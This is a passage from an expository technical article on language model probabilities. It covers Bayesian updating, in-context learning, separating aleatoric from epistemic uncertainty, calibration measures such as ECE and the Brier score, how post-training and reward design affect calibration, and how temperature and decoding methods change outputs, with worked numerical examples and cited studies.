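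The premise about evidence does not always hold. Schoenfield (2017), in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, observes that the propositions someone can learn need not exclude each other, since they might learn P on one occasion and "P and Q" on another. Suppose a friend looks at a two-letter text and reports both letters if it is "aa", only the first if it is "ab", and nothing otherwise. On hearing only that the first letter is "a", a forecaster who conditionalises on that fact gives the second letter a probability of 0.845 of being "a". But the friend would have reported a second "a", so the right probability is zero. Schoenfield proves that the most accurate rule in general is to conditionalise on having learned P, instead of on P itself. The two rules agree if the person is certain that they learn P exactly when P is true. If a writer supplied the next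 token, a reader of ordinary text meets this condition, because exactly one token from a known list comes next.

Evidence can also leave a predictor unsure of what it observed. A glimpse of a smudged letter might raise the probability that it is "a" to only 0.8. Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for updating on such evidence in 1965, but Pettigrew has shown that the most direct extension of the expected-accuracy argument does not yield this rule for any additive strictly proper score.

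Douven and Wenmackers raised a different challenge in 2017. They simulated groups of people who toss coins of the same unknown bias and average their credences with one another. A rule that favours the best explanation of the tosses gave higher average accuracy than conditionalising. Pettigrew replied that averaging is a poor way to use other people's evidence, and that the rule was compensating for it.

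### Networks without explicit hypotheses

A network can produce the forecasts of a posterior mixture without containing anything that stands for a hypothesis. In the two-writer example, the logarithm of the odds on A is

ln 1.5 + (number of "a"s − number of "b"s) × ln 9.

The forecast depends only on the difference between two counts taken from the text. A network that tracked this difference and had learned which forecast goes with each value would match the mixture exactly, even if it had no component for A or B. Feder and Urbanke suggest that transformers can work in roughly this way. The attention layers, which combine information from different positions, collect the relevant statistics, and the other layers turn them into a forecast.

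In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its context while its parameters stay fixed. Researchers have often explained it in these terms. In 2022, Xie and colleagues described it as implicit Bayesian inference about the hidden source of the text. This is difficult to check on ordinary language because, as *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) points out, nobody knows the true posterior. A model that forecasts well may be relying on heuristics or memorised templates instead.

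Feder and Urbanke avoided the problem by using artificial texts whose exact mixture they could compute. They trained transformers of up to 26 million parameters on sequences from random sources with up to 64 symbols, drawing new source parameters for every sequence. In the coin-toss experiments, one network learned from coins that landed heads either 20% or 80% of the time, and another from coins with every possible bias. On new tosses of 20% and 80% coins, the first network's total loss over 256 predictions was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. (A bit is 0.693 nats.) The gap between the two exact mixtures was 2.290 bits, so training on the narrower prior helped the network about as much as using that prior helps the exact mixture.

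Harder sources needed larger networks. In one test, each of 16 symbols encoded a hidden pair of values, and the code changed from sequence to sequence. After 1,024 symbols, the exact mixture lost 0.038 bits per symbol more than a predictor that knew everything about the source. This excess loss was 0.040 bits for eight-layer networks and 0.134 to 0.143 bits for two-layer networks, which did slightly worse than a Bayesian predictor that ignored the pairing. The eight-layer networks had also trained on more sequences, so depth may not account for the whole difference. Feder and Urbanke caution that even a close match in loss does not establish that a network computes a posterior.

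General-purpose language models have matched the theory less well. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a consequence of Bayesian updating for data whose order does not matter. The current forecast should equal the average of the possible next forecasts, weighted by the forecast probability of the observation that leads to each. The two-writer mixture has this property. After an "a", it forecasts another "a" with probability 0.845. Observing that "a" would raise the next forecast to 0.893, while observing a "b" would lower it to 0.58, and the weighted average is again 0.845.

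Falck and colleagues had Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 continue simple artificial datasets. The average forecast stayed roughly constant over short continuations but drifted in longer ones, and the models' uncertainty did not shrink with more data in the way Bayesian inference predicts. They concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. But their test assumes that the model treats the order of the data as irrelevant. Many lists in web text contain trends and runs, so a model trained on it could average over hypotheses that include some where order matters, and fail the test for that reason. The four models also date from 2022 and 2023, whereas Feder and Urbanke's networks were small and had trained on the same kind of source used to test them.

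### When every hypothesis is false

The derivation relies on one of the hypotheses being true. Suppose the text comes from a third writer, whom the forecaster has never considered and who writes "a" 60% of the time. After 60 "a"s and 40 "b"s, the odds on A are about 18 billion billion to one, and the forecast is almost exactly 0.9. From then on it loses an average of 0.984 nats per letter, compared with 0.673 for a forecast of 0.6. A forecaster who had never updated and still reported 0.58 would lose only 0.674.

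The earlier bound still holds, so the mixture is never more than 0.511 nats worse in total than A's forecasts. But A's forecasts are poor, and the bound only compares the mixture with the hypotheses it contains. Longer texts do not help, because they make the forecaster more certain of A.

Feder and Urbanke produced this failure deliberately. They trained networks on text made of 64 different symbols, each encoding a pair of values. The code was fixed this time, and the two values in each pair followed independent processes. They then scrambled the code so that no pair of independent processes fitted the text. In theory, the mixture in one such test keeps losing 2.237 bits per symbol more than a predictor that knows the source, however long the sequence. After 1,024 symbols, the exact mixture was losing 2.299 bits per symbol more than that predictor, and the network was losing 2.309 more.

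The same problem occurs temporarily when a hidden fact changes partway through a text. If A writes ten "a"s and B then takes over without warning, the forecaster needs ten more "b"s than "a"s from B to return to the original odds. In Feder and Urbanke's networks, changing both processes mid-sequence increased the loss about twice as much as changing one, as the exact mixture predicts.

### A fair coin or a settled fact

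A forecast of 50% can mean that the outcome is a matter of chance, or that the answer is already settled and the forecaster does not know it. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts from X-rays whether a bone will need a cast. The model might give 50% to scans that are truly ambiguous, or to scans that a doctor could read clearly but the model cannot tell apart. Researchers call uncertainty from chance "aleatoric" and uncertainty from ignorance "epistemic". A better model could remove only the epistemic uncertainty.

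For a known mixture, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty add up to the total. Of the 0.680 nats of entropy in the first two-writer forecast, 0.325 are aleatoric and would remain for someone who knew the writer, and the other 0.355 are epistemic and come from not knowing who is writing. The forecast of 0.58 alone doesn't determine this split, because a single writer who used "a" 58% of the time would lead to the same forecast with no epistemic part.

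Suppose each X-ray comes with one doctor's verdict and no X-ray appears twice. Among the scans that receive a 50% forecast, half the verdicts are positive whether the scans are ambiguous or clear, so more data of this kind does not help tell the two cases apart. Two independent verdicts per scan would help, because doctors always agree on clear scans, while on ambiguous ones the pairs yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes and no-no are equally common.

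Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turned this idea into a training method. They train a model with ordinary log loss to predict two independent answers to the same question, and let it see the first answer when predicting the second. Someone who already knows the exact probabilities gains nothing from seeing another person's answer, so any change in the second forecast reveals ignorance. If p(y) is the forecast for answer y, and p(y | y) is the forecast for y after seeing one expert give it, the quantity

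p(y) × (p(y | y) − p(y))

estimates how much the true probability of y varies among the questions the model cannot tell apart. It is exactly that variance if the pair forecasts are calibrated, meaning that they agree with observed frequencies. For a coin known to be fair it is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0, and for a settled question about which the model knows nothing it is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. Two letters from the same unknown writer also form such a pair, and they give 0.58 × (0.845 − 0.58) = 0.154. This is the variance of a quantity that equals 0.9 with probability 0.6 and 0.1 with probability 0.4.

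The variance limits how often the forecast can be far from the true chance. If a calibrated model gives a group of coins a 50% chance of heads with a variance of 0.0005, at least 95% of them have a true chance between 40% and 60%.

Johnson and colleagues tested the method on small images, each labelled by more than 50 people. The error in the estimated variance was 0.009 for their better model and 0.039 for an ensemble of eight networks, which estimates ignorance from how much the networks disagree. They then made the task harder by scrambling part of each image and adding more classes. The ensemble's forecasts became nearly three times as inaccurate, but its estimate of their inaccuracy stayed at 0.014. The pair model's estimate rose from 0.054 to 0.153, close to its actual error of 0.150.

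They also trained a small transformer on true statements about the digits of π, such as that a given digit is even or that its name has three letters. Many statements are true of each digit, so a low probability for a statement does not mean the model is unsure of it. For a calibrated model, the ratio p(y)/p(y | y) corrects for this. Among such a model's answers with a given ratio, the share that the real source would never give is at most 1 minus the ratio. The observed share of false statements was usually a little below this limit. The ratio sometimes exceeded 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and in rare cases it reached 10,000 or more, mostly when the sampled statement was malformed.

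Ahdritz and colleagues extended the method from pairs to any number of independent answers per question. With more answers, one can estimate the distribution of true probabilities in more detail, and the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of answers. Two answers are enough to separate the kinds of uncertainty if they are measured with the Brier score. In *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026), Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues studied how many questions with paired answers one needs to check a model's estimates of its own ignorance. In the worst case, no amount of data is enough without further assumptions. But if one adds a little random noise to the model's outputs, the error of the check falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of questions, and the same data can be used to correct the model's estimates.

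Paired answers are often unavailable, because most datasets have one answer per question and some events, such as a patient's recovery, happen only once. Copying the single answer into both places does not work, because the two answers then always agree and the result of a fair coin flip looks certain. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) proves that a pair model trained with only one real answer per question can estimate only the total uncertainty.

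Even with good pairs, the method measures uncertainty about how the source would answer, which can differ from uncertainty about the truth. If all the experts share a misconception, their answers agree, and a well-trained pair model will assign almost no epistemic uncertainty to a false answer.

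## How well language models' probabilities match the facts

Since nobody knows the true posterior for ordinary text, researchers usually check general-purpose models for a weaker property called calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a 70% probability happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability it uses.

### Measuring calibration

A forecaster can be calibrated without having the right posterior. In the two-writer example, 58% of all letters are "a", so someone who ignored the text and always reported 0.58 would be perfectly calibrated. So would someone who updated on the first letter and reported a probability of 0.845 or 0.214 that the second is "a". But the forecaster who updated has a much lower expected log loss at the second letter. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes a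 model that always has a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to check.

The most common measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers:

ECE = Σ (n(b)/N) × |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|,

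where n(b) is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 50 answers with a confidence of 0.9, of which 40 are right, and 50 with a confidence of 0.6, of which 30 are right. The gaps are 0.1 and 0, so the ECE is 0.05, or 5 percentage points.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is not a proper score. A model can bring it to zero by always reporting its overall accuracy, and its value also depends on the choice of bins. Müller, Popovič and colleagues warn in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) that a model whose confidence has collapsed into a narrow range can have a low ECE if that range happens to be near its accuracy.

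The Brier loss does not have this weakness. Write f for the forecast, y for the outcome (1 or 0), and a(f) for how often the event happens when the forecast is f. Then

E(f − y)² = E(f − a(f))² + E[a(f)(1 − a(f))],

where E stands for the average. The first term is zero for a calibrated forecaster. The second is smaller the better the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. For the second letter it is 0.244 for the forecaster who always reports 0.58 and 0.147 for the one who updates.

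### Why minimising a proper loss leads to calibration

A network that falls well short of the best possible forecast can still be calibrated. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) show in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment that depends only on its forecast, such as replacing every 0.9 with 0.8, lowers a strictly proper loss. The best single number to report for all the events forecast at 0.9 is the rate at which they happen, so changing that forecast can lower the loss unless the rate is 90%.

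The forecaster described earlier adopts the habits of whichever writer looks more likely after the first letter, and so reports a probability of 0.9 or 0.1 that the second letter is "a". The second letter is "a" 84.5% of the time when the report is 0.9 and 21.4% of the time when it is 0.1. Reporting 0.845 and 0.214 instead lowers the expected log loss from 0.501 to 0.469 nats. Someone could find this correction from a record of past forecasts and outcomes, without knowing that there are two writers.

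For squared loss with two outcomes, Błasiok and colleagues proved that a smoothed measure of a model's calibration error is at most the square root of the amount by which the best smooth adjustment to its forecasts would lower the loss. If the best adjustment would lower the loss by 0.0001, the calibration error is at most 0.01. A neural network could make such adjustments to its own forecasts with a few extra layers, so if training has continued until no easy improvements remain, the network should be close to calibrated.

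The argument fails for models that cannot adjust their forecasts freely. Logistic regression, for example, fits an S-shaped curve to the probability of a class. Suppose two classes have equally many examples, with the first spread evenly between −3 and 1 and the second between −1 and 3. The true probability of the second class is 0 below −1, one half between −1 and 1, and 1 above that. An S-shaped curve cannot follow these steps, and the one with the lowest log loss is badly miscalibrated. A constant forecast of 0.5 would be calibrated but have a higher loss.

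Many image classifiers of the 2010s were overconfident for a different reason. Developers trained them on small datasets until the classifiers fitted the training labels almost perfectly. Lowering their confidence would then have reduced the loss on new images but not on the training images. Language models train on so much text that their loss on new text is nearly the same as their loss on the training text.

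Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, apply similar reasoning to whole texts. They multiply the probabilities of all texts that a model rates above a chosen threshold by a common factor, then rescale so that the total is 1 again. When the factor is 1, the slope of the log loss with respect to the factor equals the share of the model's own output that lies above the threshold minus the share of real text that does. Unless the two shares match, a small change in the factor would lower the loss. The shares would also match for a model that gave every text the same probability, so a match does not show that a model has learned anything about language.

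### Grouping answers by meaning

On a multiple-choice question, the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D show a model's confidence directly. On an open-ended question, the same answer can be worded in many ways, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sample many responses to each question and group them by meaning. The share of responses in the largest group is the model's semantic confidence, and the model counts as right if that group's answer is correct. It is semantically calibrated if, for example, it is right on 70% of the questions where its semantic confidence is 70%.

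Log loss makes no reference to meaning, so it is not obvious that pretraining should produce this kind of calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues explain it through a particular family of adjustments. For all questions with a given semantic confidence c, multiply the probability of every response in the largest group by a common factor, eᵗ, and rescale. If the model is right on a share a of these questions, its average log loss changes by

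ln(1 − c + c eᵗ) − a t.

The slope of this expression at t = 0 is c − a. The expression is convex in t, so some factor lowers the loss if and only if c differs from a. This is the core of their theorem that a model is semantically calibrated exactly when it has local loss optimality, meaning that no adjustment in the family lowers its loss.

Suppose a model is 70% confident on a set of questions but gets only 60% of them right. The best adjustment multiplies the probability of every wording of the favoured answer by 6/7 and that of every other response by 4/3. This lowers its confidence to 60% and reduces its average log loss by 0.023 nats per question.

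The theorem does not establish that pretraining makes such adjustments. Nakkiran and colleagues conjecture that it makes all those that a network can easily learn. A theorem from 2024 partly supports this. If small networks can represent a set of adjustments, then none of those adjustments would further reduce the loss of the lowest-loss network among slightly larger ones. But this assumes an idealised search that finds the lowest-loss network, and actual training may not find it.

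The network must also be able to make the adjustment easily one token at a time. To make "Paris" a less likely answer, it must change its forecasts for the first token and those that follow. Let g be the probability that the response ends up in the favoured group if a given token comes next. The adjustment multiplies that token's probability by 1 − g + g eᵗ and then rescales. In the example above, opening with "The" leaves g at 0.7, because the sentence could still end with any city, so the probability of "The" does not change. Opening with "Paris" raises g to 1, so its probability falls by a seventh. Opening with "Rome" lowers g to 0, so its probability rises by a third.

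Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a small circuit added to the network could compute the adjusted forecasts, given the values of g. It is still a conjecture that training would produce this adjustment. Their theory therefore predicts semantic calibration when a model can predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts writing, even if it cannot identify which answer is correct.

The prediction covers only the confidence in the favoured answer, because adjusting the probabilities of all the answers together would be too complex to learn. It also applies only to questions that resemble the training text, so miscalibration on a test built around common human misconceptions, for instance, would not contradict the theory.

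### Base models, with and without reasoning

To test the theory, Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems, one at primary-school level and the other mostly at competition level, and two sets of factual questions. Each prompt contained five examples showing the model whether to answer in a few words, in a sentence, or, for mathematics, with step-by-step reasoning. For each question they drew 50 responses at temperature 1, which leaves the model's forecast unchanged.

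Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a few words or in a sentence. Small models were about as well calibrated as large ones, and calibration error did not correlate with accuracy. Earlier studies of multiple-choice questions had found that larger base models were better calibrated.

When base models reasoned step by step on mathematics, they were underconfident. Suppose that 30 of the 50 solutions to a problem reach the right answer and the other 20 contain different mistakes that lead to scattered wrong answers. The right answer forms the largest group, so the model counts as correct, but its semantic confidence is only 60%. If nearly all problems are like this, the model is right almost 100% of the time with a confidence of about 60%. That confidence matches the accuracy of a single solution drawn at random, but it is too low for the most common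 answer, which is more reliable because the mistakes rarely lead to the same wrong answer.

Shifting probability towards solutions that reach the favoured answer would lower the log loss by up to 0.51 nats per problem in this example. But the network usually cannot compute the favoured answer until it has worked through the problem, so it cannot make this shift from the first token.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested this explanation on five Qwen2.5 base models of different sizes. They trained a small add-on for each model to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of the model's final answers. On the primary-school problems, the add-ons predicted poorly when the model reasoned step by step and when the smallest model answered in sentences. Calibration error was high in the same cases. The pattern fits the theory, but the evidence is limited to 15 combinations of model and answer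 style, from one model family and one dataset.

Müller and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about long reasoning. They collected 685,000 responses to science and mathematics questions from post-trained models, sampling ten per prompt. Agreement among the final answers tracked accuracy well, while the models' stated confidence and measures built from token probabilities did not. But they summarised their results with the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, which can be high even if every confidence value is too low. They also had the models judge each multiple-choice option separately, so their results do not directly contradict the underconfidence that Nakkiran and colleagues found.

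### How post-training changes calibration

Nakkiran and colleagues found that many of the post-trained models they tested were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. They also compared three versions of a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model. The base version and a version tuned with log loss on example responses were better calibrated than a third version, which was further trained on preferences between pairs of responses. The theory would suggest this result, because log loss is proper and the preference objective is not.

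Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, made a broader comparison with six pairs of base and tuned models. The tuned models are the released chat models, whose post-training typically includes preference or reward training. The test was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and the models' confidence was read from the probabilities of the answer letters. To separate the effect of tuning from that of the chat format, they also gave the tuned models the base models' plain prompt. The table shows ECE in percentage points, and accuracy for the base model and for the tuned model in chat format.

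| Model | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat format | Accuracy, base → chat (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 | 62.8 → 69.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 | 74.0 → 79.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 | 67.7 → 73.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 | 81.4 → 83.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 | 49.5 → 58.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 | 73.0 → 74.5 |
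| Average | 6.2 | 19.3 | 22.0 | 68.1 → 72.9 |

Tuning raised the average error by 13.1 points, and the chat format added another 2.7. Both changes made every model worse, though the amounts varied widely. The tuned Gemma 3 4B in chat format has about the error it would have if it gave every answer a probability of 100%. The average Brier loss also rose, from 0.153 to 0.232, even though the models answered more questions correctly. The tuned models were also worse calibrated when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked them to state their confidence. Part of the miscalibration arises because models rate an answer more highly when it is presented as their own.

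Another experiment varied how much of the tuning a model received. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports on tasks in which a model's sampled answers should follow a specified distribution. The researchers subtracted a base model's parameters from those of its tuned version, then added between zero and 1.25 times the difference to the base model. Samples were further from the target distribution at larger multiples. Because the prompt format stayed the same, this suggests that the tuning itself causes much of the distortion.

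There is less public evidence about the leading commercial models. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that post-training made its calibration worse. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in reports on nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

### Why right-or-wrong rewards favour certainty

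A common form of post-training rewards a model with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model gives answer v with probability p(v), and v is correct with probability q(v), the expected reward is

Σ q(v) p(v).

This is the linear score, which rewards exaggeration. If "a" is correct 58% of the time, training pushes the model towards answering "a" every time. A model that always answers "a" gives it a probability of 100% but is still right only 58% of the time. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) likewise concludes that this kind of reward should be expected to produce overconfidence.

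Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that if several responses are correct, any division of the probability among them earns the full reward under a binary reward for correctness. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) therefore overstate the case in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* when they argue that, without a term that rewards variety, the best strategy always puts all its probability on a single response. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the base model, which favours one division over the others. As the penalty's weight shrinks towards zero, the best strategy approaches the base model's distribution restricted to correct responses.

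Certainty is well calibrated on questions that a model always answers correctly. When the model's information doesn't settle which answer is right, committing to the likeliest one still earns the most reward, and this makes the model overconfident. Ma and colleagues observed this while training Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems. The model was already badly overconfident before this training, and the reward made it more so. On a set of competition problems, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and their measure of overconfidence, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

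The reward can be made proper with a small change. *Narrow Decision Models* describes an open-source program that subtracts the model's probability for the sampled answer from the reward. Writing c(v) for 1 if answer v is correct and 0 otherwise, and ∇ for the gradient with respect to the parameters, the average update is

Σ p(v) (c(v) − p(v)) ∇ln p(v) = −½ ∇ Σ (c(v) − p(v))²,

which is half the update that would reduce the Brier loss directly. The direct method avoids the noise of sampling, so it is preferable when the correct answer is known. The modified reward is useful when a system learns only whether the answer it tried was right.

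### Post-trained models that stay calibrated

Post-training does not always damage calibration. Müller and colleagues found that most tuned models put nearly all their probability on one answer letter, but Mistral's did not. Among models trained to reason before answering, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 roughly kept or improved on the calibration of their base models, while OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral came to put nearly all their probability on one letter. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 considered several options in their reasoning, whereas the other two settled on an answer early. That may be why Qwen3 did much worse in the MMLU comparison, where it had to give a letter immediately. Müller and colleagues suspect that differences in training explain the pattern, but the developers have not published enough detail to confirm it.

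Developers can also train for calibration explicitly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model write a confidence q after each answer, and subtracted a Brier penalty from the usual reward:

reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer is right with probability p and the model states q = p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². Since this increases with p, the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. A log penalty would not have this property. An answer with an honest 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193 on average, whereas a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 would earn 0.

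On questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, a model trained with a Brier penalty on its stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model trained only on correctness. Their accuracies were similar, at 62.1% and 63.0%. On six other datasets, the average ECE was 0.40 for the base model, 0.46 after training only on correctness and 0.21 after training with the Brier penalty. These figures measure the confidence the model writes down, which can differ from the probabilities it assigns to the next token.

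Later studies found drawbacks to this reward. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), accuracy peaked after about 400 training steps and then fell, while the Brier score kept improving. On one dataset, a small model ended up using only three confidence values, 0, 0.1 and 0.2. Ma and colleagues also saw accuracy fall on competition problems, so they rewarded the reasoning and the stated confidence separately. Across five sets of mathematics problems, their method reduced the ECE of Qwen3-8B from 0.435 to 0.128, and accuracy was 4.3 percentage points higher than under the combined reward.

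ECE may also fall without confidence becoming more informative. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes models that began training with a habit of stating only a few confidence values. The calibration reward changed how often they used each value, which brought average confidence closer to average accuracy. But their confidence became no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, much as a model that always reports its overall accuracy can have a low ECE without separating them at all. The reward applies only to values the model states, so it does little to encourage a better value that the model almost never uses.

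Questions about future events give a model more reason to vary its confidence. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 models on forecasting questions drawn from daily news. The models became more accurate and better calibrated on events from May to August 2025, and their calibration also improved on standard benchmarks unrelated to forecasting. The choice of proper reward may still matter in such training, because two strictly proper rewards can push a model in different directions when it learns from a limited number of samples (*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, 2026).

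## What temperature does to the forecast

The program that draws tokens from a model's forecast can first sharpen or flatten the probabilities with a temperature, T, so the text may not follow the forecast even when the forecast is well calibrated.

### Raising probabilities to a power

Dividing the logits by T has the same effect as raising every probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1:

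p_T(v) = p(v)^(1/T) / Σ p(w)^(1/T).

The two forms agree because exp(z/T) is exp(z) raised to the power 1/T, and the original softmax denominator cancels.

In the two-writer example, the honest forecast for the first letter assigns "a" a probability of 0.58. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, which raises the probability of "a" to 0.58² / (0.58² + 0.42²) = 0.656. A temperature of 2 takes square roots instead and lowers it to 0.540. As T approaches 0, the probability of "a" approaches 1, and as T grows, it approaches 0.5. The next table applies four temperatures to the textbook forecast for the word after "So long and thanks for".

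| Next token | T = 0.25 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| the | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| your | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| that | under 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

The temperature enters only after the network has finished its computation. For a given context the network outputs the same logits at every T, so its forecast for the first letter stays at 0.58 even if the program draws "a" every time. (In a longer text the temperature affects which tokens enter the context, and through them the later forecasts.)

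Pretraining computes the log loss from the unadjusted forecast, not from the distribution that a temperature of 0.5 or 2 produces. If the adjusted probability at T = 0.5, which is 0.656, were scored as a forecast, its expected log loss would be 0.693 nats, compared with 0.680 for the unadjusted 0.58. At T = 0.25, the adjusted probability is 0.784 and the expected loss would be 0.785 nats. As T approaches 0, the expected loss approaches infinity.

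A low temperature sharpens the mixture as a whole rather than making the program write like one of the two writers. A temperature of 0.147 would turn 0.58 into 0.9, which is writer A's probability for "a". But after one "a", when the honest forecast is 0.845, the same temperature would give 0.99999, which neither writer would use.

### Greedy decoding and truncation

Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, is the limit of temperature sampling as T approaches 0. Truncation removes the least probable tokens and rescales the rest. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, so with k = 2 the textbook forecast becomes 0.57 for "all" and 0.43 for "the". Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9 it keeps "all", "the" and "your", which total 0.92. Unlike top-k, it keeps more tokens when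 the forecast is more spread out.

Both methods deal with the many odd tokens that are improbable individually but not collectively. Suppose one sensible token has a probability of 0.99 and 100,000 others share the remaining 0.01 equally. At T = 0.9 their combined share falls from 1% to 0.17%. At T = 1.5 it rises to 68%, and at T = 2 to 97%. Real forecasts are less extreme, but the example shows why raising the temperature can produce nonsense before it produces variety. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, conclude that a higher temperature often does not make a model's output cover more of the range of real text. In their analysis, it helps only if training has already pushed the model towards coverage.

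A truncated distribution would be a worse forecast than a mildly sharpened one. It gives the removed tokens zero probability, so its log loss is infinite whenever one of them occurs.

Some services no longer let users choose these settings. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list temperature, top-p and top-k among the parameters that can cause an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, which the company launched in October 2026. OpenRouter (2026), which gives access to many companies' models, lists the same three as unsupported on Claude Opus 4.7, and its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* does so for Claude Sonnet 5. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 evidently still accepts them, since Anthropic warned in a November note that changing them may leave the text without the company's watermark. Even when users can't change the settings, the company still has to use some decoding rule, so the draws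 may not follow the forecast exactly. Anyone running an open-weight model can use any temperature.

### Temperature fitted to outcomes

Researchers also use temperature to make forecasts better calibrated. In 2017, Guo and colleagues showed that a single temperature could correct much of the overconfidence in image classifiers. They ran a trained classifier on held-out examples, chose the T that gave the lowest log loss, and used it for later forecasts. Temperature does not change the order of the options, so the classifier's top answer and accuracy stay the same.

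For example, the forecaster who adopts the habits of whichever writer looks more likely after the first letter gives a probability of 0.9 to a repeat of that letter, but it repeats only 82% of the time. The best single temperature, 1.45, turns 0.9 into 0.82 and lowers the expected log loss from 0.501 to 0.471 nats. This is close to the 0.469 of the exact correction, which no single temperature can make because a temperature treats the two letters alike.

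Pretraining already does something like this fitting for a base model, because scaling up the last layer's weights has the same effect as lowering the temperature. If training has converged, the best temperature on the training text is therefore 1. Post-training can change the best temperature. The tuned chat models in the MMLU comparison were overconfident, so correcting them would require a temperature above 1.

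People who want accurate or predictable answers usually choose a temperature below 1, which makes an overconfident distribution even more overconfident. A temperature fitted to minimize log loss uses the same formula, but the adjusted probabilities are still a forecast. When people choose the temperature for style or benchmark accuracy, the resulting probabilities describe only how often the program will draw each token.

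### Matching the source or getting one answer right

Sampling from perfect forecasts at temperature 1 reproduces the true distribution over texts, but Trauger and Tewari prove that any other temperature does so only for uniform or deterministic distributions. Temperature T multiplies each token's probability p(v) by p(v)^(1/T − 1), then rescales the results to sum to 1. The rescaling cancels this factor only if it is the same for every possible token, which happens only when all possible tokens are equally likely or there is just one.

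A program with another goal may still do better at a different temperature. If it earns a point for guessing the first letter in the two-writer example, plain sampling is right 51.3% of the time (0.58² + 0.42²), sampling at T = 0.5 is right 52.5% of the time, and greedy decoding, which always answers "a", is right 58% of the time. Greedy decoding is the best decision here, but sharpening the distribution misreports the model's belief. Someone who saw only the greedy answers could wrongly infer that the model was certain.

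With longer texts, even the best decision can be hard to find. Suppose that a source produces two-letter texts with these probabilities:

P(ab) = 0.45, P(ba) = 0.275, P(bb) = 0.275.

The first letter is "b" with probability 0.55, so greedy decoding starts with "b" and ends with a text of probability 0.275. If only a completely correct text earns a point, the best answer is "ab". If each correct letter earns a point, the best answer is "bb", which averages 1.275 points compared with 1.175 for "ab", because "b" is more likely than "a" in both positions.

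Trauger and Tewari tested deterministic decoders that look ahead at the possible continuations before choosing each token, using randomly generated sources with up to eight symbols. When outputs were scored by the number of correct tokens, the decoders missed the best output about 10% of the time, even on short texts from highly predictable sources. Looking further ahead does not always help, since for some sources a decoder with a shorter lookahead finds the best text while one with a longer lookahead misses it.

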